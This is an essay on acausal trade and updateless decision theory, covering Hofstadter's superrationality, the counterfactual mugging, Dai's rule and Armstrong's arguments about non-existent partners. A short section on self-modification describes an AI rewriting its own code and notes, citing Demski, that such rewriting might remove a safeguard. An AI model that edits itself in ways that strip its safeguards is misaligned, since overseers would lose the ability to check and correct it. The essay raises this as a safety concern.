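# Whether Acausal Trade Requires That Its Partners Actually Exist

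## What is acausal trade, and what would it mean for a partner not to exist?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot causally affect each other. Each agent benefits the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. An agent is anything that chooses in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. Typical examples put the agents in different universes, or so far apart that no signal can travel between them. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and its proponents have developed it mostly in essays and on web forums such as LessWrong.

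Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, gives the usual example of two civilisations, A, which cares about animal welfare, and B, which cares about beautiful paperclips. If A makes some paperclips and B gives some animals happy lives, each may end up with more of what it values than if it had pursued only its own goals, although neither will ever see what the other did. The trade only works if A cares about animals it can never reach. This is less demanding than it sounds, since many people care about strangers in countries they will never visit.

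Acausal traders rely on prediction in place of conversation and a contract. In an ordinary trade, according to the essay *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, the parties interact at the start, when each learns what the other wants, and at the end, when each checks that the other has delivered. Acausal traders can't interact at either point, so A has to work out from general knowledge what sort of civilisation B is likely to be, what it would want, and how it would reason about a civilisation like A.

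If B predicts A well, A has a reason to keep its side of the trade even though B could never find out whether it did. Suppose A plans to enjoy B's help and make no paperclips. B predicts that plan and does nothing for animals. A therefore cannot get B's help without giving its own. Either both help or neither does, and A prefers that both help. This argument depends on B's prediction varying with what A actually chooses. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that if the reward would arrive whatever one does, there is no reason to do anything in return for it.

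In many accounts of acausal trade, A simulates B on a computer, the simulated B simulates A, and so on without end. Critch, who has proved theorems about when such trades are feasible, thinks this picture is wrong. Each side can instead write an argument or a formal proof about the other, which takes far less computation and need not lead to an infinite regress.

Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes an agent playing a cooperation game against its copy in the next room from one playing against its copy in the next universe. The copies in neighbouring rooms will meet afterwards, and that prospect can influence them. Armstrong reserves the phrase "fully acausal" for agents whose futures never interact. The question in this report is whether trade requires such agents to exist.

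### From superrationality to trade between strangers

The starting point was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, later collected in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) described playing the game by letter with twenty friends. Each sent in a single C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

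Hofstadter argued that purely rational players should cooperate. If reasoning determines the answer, every player will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The choice is then between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. He called players *superrational* when they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on.

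Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, which disappointed him. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Most of the cooperators' choices were not evidence for his argument either. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The experiment does not refute the claim about ideal reasoners, but it does show that clever people who know they are in the same position cannot count on making the same choice.

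The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave the idea a more general basis. His book *Good and Real* (2006) treats choice as possible in a fully deterministic universe, and his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* draws out the consequences. On his account, an agent chooses by asking what *would be* the case *if* it acted in a certain way, and this relation can hold without causation. His main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the closed box does not cause the million to be there, but the million would be there if the player took only that box, and Drescher thinks this is reason enough to do so.

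Drescher then argued that the person who benefits need not be the one who repays, because one person's decision to help a second may mirror a third person's decision to help the first. He acknowledged that he offered intuitions and no formal theory, that his argument assumes perfectly rational players who know the others are perfectly rational too, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of less rational players.

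Unlike Hofstadter's case, acausal trade does not require the parties to resemble each other. A and B can have different goals and ways of thinking, as long as each can predict the other. Hofstadter's friends also knew that nineteen other people had received the letter, whereas a civilisation wondering about partners in another universe does not know whether any exist.

### Possible worlds and priors

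Decision theorists use possible worlds to reason about partners who may not exist. A possible world is a complete way that reality could be, including every distant galaxy and any other universes there are. A partner in another universe therefore belongs to the same possible world as the agent who trades with it. Such a partner is an *actual agent*, meaning that it exists somewhere in reality. A *merely possible agent* could have existed but does not exist anywhere.

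A *prior* is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible worlds before taking any observation into account. *Updating* means revising those weights to reflect what the agent observes, then choosing by the revised weights. The agent drops the worlds that the observation excludes and scales up the remaining weights so that they again add to one. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might face.

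Three decision theories treat acausal trade differently. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, so it gives an agent no reason to help a partner whom no act can affect. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go given that one performs them, so an agent can count a partner's matching choice in favour of helping. Updateless decision theory ranks whole policies by their expected value under the agent's prior probabilities, and an agent who follows it keeps to the best policy even after observing facts that rule out some of the worlds that made it best.

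### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of short posts, gives a model simple enough to calculate with. There are N rooms, and the agent in room i exists with probability p<sub>i</sub>. Each agent wants to maximise its utility u<sub>i</sub>, a number that measures how well things go by its standards. It can act only in its own room, where it may give up some utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are. Armstrong leaves aside infinite universes and the problem of how to bargain over the gains. He also assumes that an agent has no obligation to promote goals it might have had if things had gone differently. This last assumption divides those who require existing partners from those who do not.

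Suppose agents A and B each exist with probability 1/2, independently of each other. There are four possible worlds, each with probability 1/4: both agents exist, only A does, only B does, or neither does. If A exists, it can rule out the two worlds where it doesn't, which leaves two worlds with probability 1/2 each. B exists in one of them, so A assigns probability 1/2 to B's existence.

Now let helping cost A an amount c, and let B's help be worth b to A, with both amounts in A's own utility. Assume that B, if it exists, makes the same choice as A. An agent that updates should then help if

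b · P(partner exists, given that I do) > c.

With c = 1 and b = 10, the left side is 10 × 1/2 = 5, which exceeds 1, so A should help and expects a net gain of 4. A should help whenever the probability is above 1/10, the point at which the expected gain equals the cost.

The probability in the rule depends on how the two agents' existences are correlated, as well as on how likely each agent is to exist on its own. Armstrong makes this explicit in a later post in the series, where he uses the joint probability that both agents exist. Dividing it by the probability that A exists gives the probability A needs, that B exists given that A does. In every row of the table, each agent has a prior probability of 1/2 of existing, and b and c are as before.

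| How the two are related | Weight of "both exist" | P(B exists, given A) | A's expected gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | +4 |
| Seldom together | 1/20 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Never together | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The assumption that B's choice mirrors A's matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose B is only 20 percentage points more likely to help if A helps than if A does not. With P at 1/2, the expected return is then 10 × 1/2 × 0.2 = 1, which only equals what A gives up by helping. Drescher's open question about imperfect reasoners is in effect about how large this difference in likelihood is.

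Doubt about a partner's existence also makes the remaining trades smaller. Suppose that A and B can each give as much help as they like, that each unit is worth 1 to the recipient, and that the giver's loss per additional unit rises in proportion to the amount already given, reaching 1 after a full unit. If each is certain the other exists, each gives one unit, losing 1/2 and receiving 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each assigns probability 1/2 to the other's existence, each gives half a unit, losing 1/8 for an expected return of 1/4, a net gain of 1/8. Halving the probability therefore cuts the net gain to a quarter of its original size. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", since the partner is less likely to exist and gives less if it does.

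### Known, uncertain and absent partners

Discussions of acausal trade often conflate situations that differ under the rule. An agent may know that its partner exists, as Hofstadter's friends did. P is then 1, and the only doubt is whether the two choices are correlated.

The agent may instead be unsure whether a partner exists, as anyone considering partners beyond the reach of light usually is. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* compares this with buying from a seller who might not deliver, where the buyer offers less to account for the risk and refuses to buy if the risk is too high. Commenters on the essay reply that a buyer knows a good deal about a seller, whereas an acausal trader knows nothing about any particular partner. There are more conceivable partners than atoms in the visible universe, and for every one that would reward an act, there may be another that would punish it. This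 is a serious objection to most proposed trades, because it implies that the expected benefit is very small or that the possible rewards and punishments cancel out. But an agent who accepts the objection is still weighing what it would give up against uncertain benefits, as the buyer does.

The remaining possibility is that the agent knows its partner does not exist. For example, an early accident in an otherwise lifeless universe might determine which of two species ever builds a civilisation. The species that does can be sure that the other civilisation does not exist. The bottom row of the table covers this case. Armstrong's agent, once it exists, has "no compunction" about ignoring the goals of an agent that could not have existed alongside it. An updating agent must also ignore those goals, since it would otherwise give up 1 and get nothing in return.

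A trader need not know that its partner exists, but it doesn't follow that the partner need not exist. The uncertain trader helps for the sake of those worlds in which a real partner delivers, much as someone buys a lottery ticket that may be worthless but doesn't value a losing ticket after the draw. Helping a partner known to be absent needs a different reason, usually the updateless one. Before the accident that determined which species would exist, a policy of mutual help looked good for both, and according to this argument, learning how the accident turned out is no reason to abandon it. The same reasoning supports paying in the *counterfactual mugging*, where a predictor asks for money after a lost coin toss because it would have rewarded someone who would pay, had the toss gone the other way.

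The most extreme case is a *logically impossible agent*, one whose existence would contradict logic or mathematics. Suppose a digit far out in the decimal expansion of pi is odd. No consistent world contains an agent that holds a correct proof that the digit is even. Before anyone computes the digit, though, odd and even seem as likely as heads and tails. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is settled but not yet computed. If an agent may honour a bargain with a partner who would have existed only if a coin had landed differently, it needs some reason to refuse one with a partner who would have existed only if the digit had been even.

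The dispute is whether an agent can have reason to benefit a partner that it knows does not exist. Armstrong thinks not, and he likens pre-existence deals, the bargains that agents would have struck before it was settled which of them would exist, to "selling non-existence insurance too late". If he is right, the scope for acausal trade depends on how large the universe is and what lives in it. So does the case for proposals such as evidential cooperation in large worlds, which asks people to treat their own choices as evidence about those of distant agents. Defenders of updateless choice answer that a fixed prior is enough, without a multiverse, and some would extend this even to impossible partners. Others doubt that the distinction between actual and merely possible worlds matters so much, either because they hold that every possible world is real or because they read the prior as a measure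 of how much one cares about each world.

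## Why would anyone pay for a benefit in a world that did not happen?

If an agent knows its partner never existed, that partner could have helped it only in a possible world that did not happen. We need only one player to ask whether such a benefit can ever justify giving something up. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) uses Omega, a predictor common in puzzles of this kind. Omega is completely honest and can work out what a person would do even in a situation that never arises.

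Omega tells the player that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid the $100 on tails. Paying will change nothing else in reality. The player had never heard of the game before, so they had no chance to sign a contract or make a promise about it.

| Policy | If heads (prior weight 1/2) | If tails (prior weight 1/2) | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
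|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. By the time Omega asks for the money, the player knows the coin landed tails, so paying loses $100. Both sides accept these figures but disagree over whether the player should use the probabilities from before the toss or those from after learning the result.

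### Ruling out real beneficiaries

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If Omega had tossed a quantum coin and this view were right, another version of the player really would have seen heads and collected $10,000, so paying would help someone who exists.

Nesov's postscript rules out rewards in other branches or later rounds as reasons to pay. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and the player does not care about the rest. The deal is also offered only once. A deterministic coin can still count as fair, because the probability of 1/2 expresses the player's ignorance before hearing the result. One commenter on Nesov's post points out that Omega might not have tossed the coin yet, and might only foresee that a toss a thousand years from now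 will come up tails. Another adds that Omega must have decided to play without using this foresight. Otherwise it could offer the game only when it knew it would collect, and the player would be wrong to give heads a probability of 1/2.

Several commenters would pay for a reason that the postscript doesn't rule out. Omega might find out what the player would do on tails by running a detailed simulation, and the simulated player would also hear that the coin had landed tails. If the player is the simulation, the coin really landed heads, and agreeing to pay earns the real player $10,000. If the player gives this probability 1/2, the expected value of paying is again 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, but the calculation no longer includes a world that the player knows isn't actual. To exclude this reason for paying, Omega has to predict the player's choice without creating anyone who might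 be the player, for example by proving something about how the player makes decisions.

With these stipulations, someone who pays gives up real money for a payoff they know nobody anywhere receives. This makes the mugging a cleaner test than most examples of acausal trade, in which a real partner might exist somewhere in a large enough universe.

### The updateless rule

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a rule on which the player should pay. He treats an agent as a program that takes a string containing all its memories and sensory data and returns its decision as another string. The physical universe is a larger program that runs the agent. The agent does not know which universe it is in, so it has a list of candidate programs, a weight for each, and a utility function that scores how each one runs. It works out how all the candidates would run for each possible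 output, then picks the output with the highest weighted score.

The agent never sets a candidate's weight to zero because of what it observes. If the agent's output on its present input makes no difference to a candidate, that candidate scores the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the mugging, the heads world does affect it. Dai writes the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (His Omega asks for money on heads, but the sides are switched here to match Nesov's version.) On tails the agent ends with nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses. On heads it ends with $10,100 if Omega predicts that it would have paid, and $100 otherwise. Paying is therefore worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × $10,100 = $5,050 and refusing is worth $100, a difference of $4,950, as before.

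Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to work. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whatever the player's policy, then paying beats refusing by $5,000 × (2q − 1) − $50 on average. This is positive whenever q is above 0.505, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss.

In its general form the rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) · U(π, w),

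where P(w) is the prior weight of world w and U(π, w) is how well things go in w if the agent follows π. An updating agent replaces P(w) with P(w | observation), the weight of w given what it has seen. Dai's first version chose an output only for the input at hand, and he later revised it to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. This matters when the best action in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping before it receives any input, and afterwards only has to look up what the best one prescribes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count this move to choosing policies as one of two recent insights in the field.

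An agent that follows the rule still learns from evidence in the ordinary way. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the chance that each will be red. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score is to give the fraction of red balls among those left, so the agent predicts 5/10 for the first ball and, if that one was red, 4/9 for the second. An updating agent would make the same predictions, because a prediction made after a red ball affects the score only in worlds where the first ball was red. Updating multiplies the weights of all those worlds by the same number, which cannot change which prediction is best. In the mugging, what the player does on tails also affects what happens on heads, so the two methods give different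 answers.

Dai leaves open what the weights mean. He suggests that a general decision theory should cover every mathematical structure, either because all of them might exist physically or because the agent might have preferences about them, in which case they wouldn't need to exist. So the rule doesn't require the heads world to exist anywhere. But it doesn't explain why a player who has seen the coin land tails should follow it. The arguments for paying are meant to give a reason.

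### Committing before the toss

A player who knew about the game in advance could commit to paying. In Nesov's example, the player signs a contract with a third party and forfeits $1,000 for refusing Omega. On tails, the player would then rather pay $100 than lose $1,000, and Omega, foreseeing this, would hand over the $10,000 on heads. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, almost everyone agrees that a player who can commit beforehand should do so, and the dispute is only about players who did not.

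The agreement doesn't settle that dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing the same manoeuvre in Newcomb's problem, says that people who bind themselves turn their future selves into automata that no longer decide based on what they then know and want. The value of a contract is therefore a reason to have one, but it doesn't establish that a player without a contract should act as if there were one.

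Being unable to commit can be expensive. Suppose the player must pay $1 before the toss to enter the game, and is still asked for $100 on tails. Entering is worth an average of $4,949 to someone who will pay on tails. Someone who enters and then refuses loses the dollar every time and never wins anything. A player who foresees refusing will stay out and get nothing. Decision theorists call such a player dynamically inconsistent, because on tails they reject a plan they would have endorsed before the toss. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both causal and evidential decision theory have this defect. The evidential agent refuses because, once it knows the coin landed tails, paying is no longer evidence that it will receive anything.

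### Rewriting oneself into a payer

An agent that can edit its own code can commit itself to paying without a third party. Suppose an AI that updates on everything it observes expects to meet Omega tomorrow, and the coin has not yet been tossed. The AI can predict that it would refuse to pay on tails, which makes the game worth nothing to it. If it rewrote itself to pay, the game would be worth $4,950 on average, so by its current standards it should do so. A commenter on Nesov's post who works on AI concludes that decision theories that recommend refusing are hardly worth studying, since any agent that used one would replace it.

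Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties an agent keeps as it modifies itself, which Demski calls "tiling", and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. The motive is safety, since an AI that expects to disagree with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and the modification might remove a safeguard along with the inconsistency.

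This is probably the best argument for paying, because it appeals only to standards that an updating agent already accepts. But the agent applies those standards before the toss, when the coin may still land heads and the $10,000 may still be real. It rewrites itself to get money it might actually receive, so the argument gives it no reason to value anything in a world it knows to be non-actual. The argument also doesn't apply to every game. If the agent already knew when it rewrote itself that a certain coin had landed tails, it would see paying in that game as a loss and would rewrite itself to refuse.

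### Playing more than once

Paying is easy to defend if Omega returns repeatedly. Over a hundred rounds, a payer can expect about fifty prizes and fifty payments, for a net gain of $495,000. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that someone who expects to face the problem repeatedly should pay because this raises the chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. He also suggested that most people will agree to pay if they imagine Omega as a regular feature of the world. Causal decision theory also seems to favour paying here, because the payment helps cause a later prize.

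The same consideration may explain why paying feels right in more realistic cases. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a lottery with two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. A neighbour buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend who is out, the ticket loses, and the neighbour asks the friend for the money. Readers tended to think the friend should pay, but one noted that the friend has a long relationship with the neighbour, and the $100 is partly an investment in it. Anyone who wants neighbours to keep doing such favours has a reason to pay that has nothing to do with the winning ticket. Nesov made his deal a one-off to exclude such reasons, so our intuitions about neighbours don't help much in judging it.

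### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong contributor known as Cousin_it independently found a variant in which refusing costs the player money however the coin lands. In Leong's restatement, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses a coin, tells the player the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays $10,000 if it predicts the player would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

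| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma between the player who sees heads and the player who sees tails. Whatever the other would do, each saves $100 by refusing. If both refuse, the player gets nothing, and if both pay, the player is $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. An updateless agent pays whether it sees heads or tails, while an agent that considers only the world it is in, and treats its choice in the other as separate, never pays.

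Leong at one stage took the variant as a reason to pay in the original game too, and it does show that someone who ignores what they would have done in other circumstances can lose real money. But a person who refuses to pay Omega in Nesov's game can consistently pay in this one. If the player reasons the same way after heads as after tails, then a player who pays now would also have paid had the coin landed the other way, and Omega rewards this with $10,000 in the actual world. Such a player thinks about a non-actual world without caring what anyone would gain there.

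Asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails makes the two choices less alike. A player can then no longer assume that both versions would do the same, and has a stronger reason to settle on a policy for both sides and keep to it, which brings in $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. This is a good argument for choosing policies rather than single actions, but the player still actually receives the gains that support it.

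*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls this the difference between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases. In an all-upside case, an agent who decides from an earlier point of view does better by the chooser's own lights. Nesov's game is a mixed-upside case, in which the gains go to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes in, and whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on one's prior. According to the essay, one can construct decision theories that collect the all-upside gains and forgo the others. A player can therefore accept the lesson of the symmetric game and still refuse to pay Omega in the original.

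### Hearing of the game too late

Nesov's player first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and so seems to have nothing to gain by paying. An early commenter proposed the rule "do whatever my past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge", but soon noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails and committed to refusing. So the rule has to refer to a past self who knew the terms of the game but not the result of the toss. Nobody in Nesov's story was ever in that position. Another commenter asks why the player should decide from that position rather than use what they know now.

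In a discussion of Newcomb's problem in *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues that there is no independent justification for measuring success from any perspective other than that of the agent who is choosing. DiGiovanni denies that rational people's habit of carrying out their intentions commits them to honouring an earlier point of view. Usually either nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or the intention was binding and left nothing to decide. In the mugging, something relevant has changed, because the player has learned how the coin landed.

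The objection is much weaker for future games. Following the self-modification argument, anyone who has read about the mugging can resolve today to pay in any game of this type, without knowing when Omega will come or what it will offer. If the resolution holds, they will be disposed to pay when Omega arrives, even if the coin landed before they heard of it, as long as they had no information about the result when they resolved.

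The objection is much harder to answer when the agent was never uncertain about the outcome. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so a causal or evidential agent would never have had a reason to rewrite itself to pay under a blue sky. Only an agent that was updateless from the start, or that cares directly about the people under the green sky, has a reason to pay.

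*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the reason to pay as separate from decision theory, something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes paying less mysterious, since people do stick to plans they no longer find convenient. It also means that someone who feels no such loyalty, or who never had a past self with anything at stake, can refuse without making a mistake in reasoning.

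The value of resolving to pay also depends on which other predictors the player might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If a player will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Commenters replied that in the mugging Omega has already appeared, so No-mega is irrelevant. An updateless agent can't use this reply, because it doesn't discard possible worlds when it learns which predictor has appeared. It can only answer that its prior gave No-mega little weight.

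The larger the prize, the less a player's willingness to pay shows about how much they care about the heads world. If the player values money in the heads world at one-fiftieth of money in hand, the $10,000 counts for $200, which is still twice the cost, so the player pays. Someone unsure whether non-actual benefits matter might pay for much the same reason, as a hedge. If the prize were $101, the player would pay only if they gave the heads world at least 100/101 of the weight of the actual one. An agent who follows Dai's rule would still pay, for an expected gain of 50 cents before the toss. Many people who would pay in the original game would probably refuse in this one, which would mean that they have some concern for the other world but are not fully updateless.

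### What Omega supplies

The mugging is an easier case than a trade because the person who would have benefited on heads is the player. The two versions of the player want the same things and value money equally, so they have no gains to bargain over, and anyone who pays can see it as looking after themselves. But in the example of the two species and the early accident, the species that exists needs a reason to spend resources on the goals of strangers who were never born.

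Omega also provides much of what traders would have to work out for themselves. It actually exists, and it tells the player the terms of the deal and the result of the toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted the player's answer and handed over the money. The coin also fixes the weight of each outcome at one half. A civilisation considering whether to help a merely possible one has no such informant, and no coin to fix how much prior weight the other's world deserves. That other world would have no Omega either, so the civilisation there would have had to predict, unaided, the choices of a civilisation that did not exist in its world.

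The mugging thus supports the conclusion that, if Dai's rule is right, a benefit can count even if it falls in a world that did not happen. None of the arguments from commitment, repetition or symmetry establishes that the rule is right for players who updated all along and first hear of the game after the toss. Extending the rule to a partner with different goals takes a further step, which Armstrong rejects, arguing that no agent can commit itself before it exists.

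## Does the argument extend from one's own counterfactual self to other agents?

Dai's rule covers a second agent without modification. Suppose agent 1 wants animals to have happy lives and agent 2 wants beautiful paperclips. They are considering a policy under which each, if it exists, uses some of its resources to further the other's goal. Helping lowers the helper's utility by c and raises the other agent's utility by b. Suppose also that neither would help unless the other would, so the choice is between mutual help and none.

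Agent 1 pays c in every possible world that contains agent 1, and it gets b in every world that contains agent 2. By its prior, the policy is therefore worth b · P(2 exists) − c · P(1 exists), and the deal is good for agent 1 if

b · P(2 exists) > c · P(1 exists).

Agent 2's condition is the same with the two probabilities swapped. In the case where an early accident allows only one of two species to build a civilisation, let each species have a prior probability of 1/2, and let c = 1 and b = 10.

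| World | Prior weight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 exists | 1/2 | −1 | +10 |
| Only agent 2 exists | 1/2 | +10 | −1 |
| Value before the accident | | +4.5 | +4.5 |

After the accident, the agent that exists knows which row it is in. Helping lowers its payoff by 1, and the agent that would have helped it never existed, so the deal is worth −1. The counterfactual mugging has the same structure, except that Omega's player exists in both worlds, whereas agent 1 does not exist in the world where its payoff arrives.

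An agent that updates on its own existence rates helping at +4 if the two agents exist independently and at −1 if they never coexist. The prior-based rule values the deal at +4.5 in both cases, because its formula uses only each agent's own chance of existing. Whether each agent gains depends on the ratio of those chances. If agent 1 had a 95% chance of existing and agent 2 had 5%, agent 1 would rate the deal at 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 and refuse, while agent 2 would rate it at +9.45. They could still agree on unequal terms. If agent 1 gave a quarter as much help at a quarter of the loss to itself, it would gain about 0.26 and agent 2 about 2.3.

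### What agent 1 has to value

The +10 in agent 1's column occurs in a world where agent 1 does not exist, so the case for the deal depends entirely on agent 1 valuing what happens there.

Suppose agent 1 counts a world's goods only if it exists in that world. It then gains b only where both agents exist, so it accepts the deal only if b · P(both exist) > c · P(1 exists). Dividing both sides by P(1 exists) gives the rule for an agent that updates. An updateless agent can therefore still refuse the deal because its utility function ignores worlds where it doesn't exist. If only one of the two agents can exist, such an agent values the deal at −1/2 from the start.

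Whether the premise is plausible depends on the goal. An agent that wants only its own survival or enjoyment gets nothing from a world where it doesn't exist. Agent 1 wants happy animals, and agent 2 can provide those whether or not agent 1 was ever born. Many human goals are like this, and people act on them when they write wills. But a will concerns the real future, while the deal requires agent 1 to care about animals in a history that never took place.

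LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade* defends this kind of concern with examples. People wish the long-dead had not suffered, grow attached to fictional characters, and are upset to read that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact, even when other reports claim it never existed. The dead were real, though, and the artefact may have been. Fiction is the closest parallel, and few readers would pay to give a character a happier ending that nobody would ever read.

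### Bargains before anyone exists

In one of the posts in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong illustrates the prior-based deal with disembodied "waiting souls", one for each utility function, who negotiate before the universe begins and before anything has determined which agents will exist. He borrows the device from the philosopher John Rawls. Gustafsson and Mogensen, in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, describe the underlying view as one on which principles of justice correspond to what rational, mutually disinterested people would collectively choose behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls's parties do not know what place they will have in society, and Armstrong extends this ignorance to whether they will exist at all.

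The souls have to decide how much each utility function should count. If they weighted all of them equally, a soul with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one that was nearly certain to exist, and its weight would drop abruptly to nothing when its chance reached zero. Armstrong therefore has them weight each utility by the probability that its holder exists, so that both agents maximise

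p<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>.

If agent 1 exists, it then helps agent 2 until providing one more unit of benefit would mean losing p<sub>2</sub>/p<sub>1</sub> units itself. This applies the prior-based rule to each additional unit.

Such a bargain avoids Armstrong's "double decrease". In the earlier example of agents that can give as much help as they like, an updating agent with even odds of having a partner gave only half a unit. Under the souls' agreement, p<sub>2</sub>/p<sub>1</sub> is 1, so each agent gives a full unit, as if it were certain that the other existed. By the prior, each expects to gain 1/2 from the other's help and lose 1/4 by giving its own, a net gain of 1/4. An agent that already exists expects only to break even, since it loses 1/2 and expects 1/2 back.

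Armstrong gets the more familiar kind of trade in a version he calls "existing souls", which multiplies each agent's utility by 1 if the agent exists at some point in the universe and by 0 if it does not. This amounts to assuming that an agent has no stake in worlds where it never exists.

If every possible agent joined the bargain, they would all maximise the same function, the probability-weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and little of what they did could be called trade. With a thousand equally likely agents, the one that happened to exist would give its own goals a thousandth of the total weight. It might not pursue them at all if its surroundings suited another agent's goals better. The wiki entry gives a small example of this specialisation, in which one program needs time to achieve its goals and another needs space. If the first is in an environment with plenty of space and little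 time, the best design for it, judged over all the environments it might have faced, may be to run the second program instead, provided that the second would do the same for it.

### Insurance against never existing

In a separate post of the series, Armstrong argues that no existing agent has a reason to honour such a bargain. He begins with the premise that agents abandon causal decision theory because they profit by doing so. A causal agent that expects a Newcomb problem will rewrite itself to take one box, because the predictor will then put the million in it. This change is clumsy, since the agent will take one box only when the predictor makes its forecast after the rewriting. Functional decision theory, a relative of updateless theory, recognises the link between a choice and an earlier prediction of it. A causal agent that understood this link would immediately rewrite itself to take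 one box in every case.

He argues that the same motive gives an agent no reason to pay if it first hears of the counterfactual mugging after the toss. Armstrong adds a version in which the coin is replaced by the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. Someone who has not yet done the multiplication is unsure of the answer, much as they would be of a coin toss. The sensible thing to do is work out the answer, and nobody would commit themselves because of the uncertainty instead. In his view, an agent that learns it is on the winning side has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

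Most agents can avoid being caught out in this way by rewriting themselves early, but an agent that does not exist yet cannot. Armstrong imagines Omega telling a person that they had an even chance of being born as someone else, with radically different and stupid values. The person would gain nothing by serving those values. They also could not have gained by promising to do so earlier, because they could not agree to anything until they existed, and by then the draw had already been settled in their favour. Fire insurance is different because a house owner can buy it before knowing whether the house will burn.

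Armstrong considers one way around this. If someone had simulated both agents before either existed, the simulations could have negotiated a deal and benefited from it. The real agent would still have no reason to keep the deal unless it was unsure whether it was the simulation. With the figures above, agreeing is worth 4.5 to the simulation and −1 to the real agent, so an agent in doubt should agree if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that it is the simulation.

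Armstrong also allows two exceptions. The first is a large network of agents committed to the deal and prepared to enforce it. Keeping the deal could then be worthwhile, but only because real agents would punish or reward those who deal with them. The second is modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real. If worlds without us exist and we care about what happens in them, we would want such deals. Armstrong classes this as ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical difference between another real world and a part of our own that we cannot reach.

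### How an updateless agent can answer

Armstrong shows that an existing agent that refuses the bargain would not gain by changing its mind. The same is true of an agent that accepts it. An agent that follows the prior-based rule from the moment it exists rates helping at +4.5 and refusing at 0, so it doesn't want to rewrite itself into a refuser. Both agents pass a test of self-approval that causal decision theory fails. Armstrong's argument therefore gives a good reason for an agent that updates to stay as it is, but it doesn't show that the other agent is mistaken.

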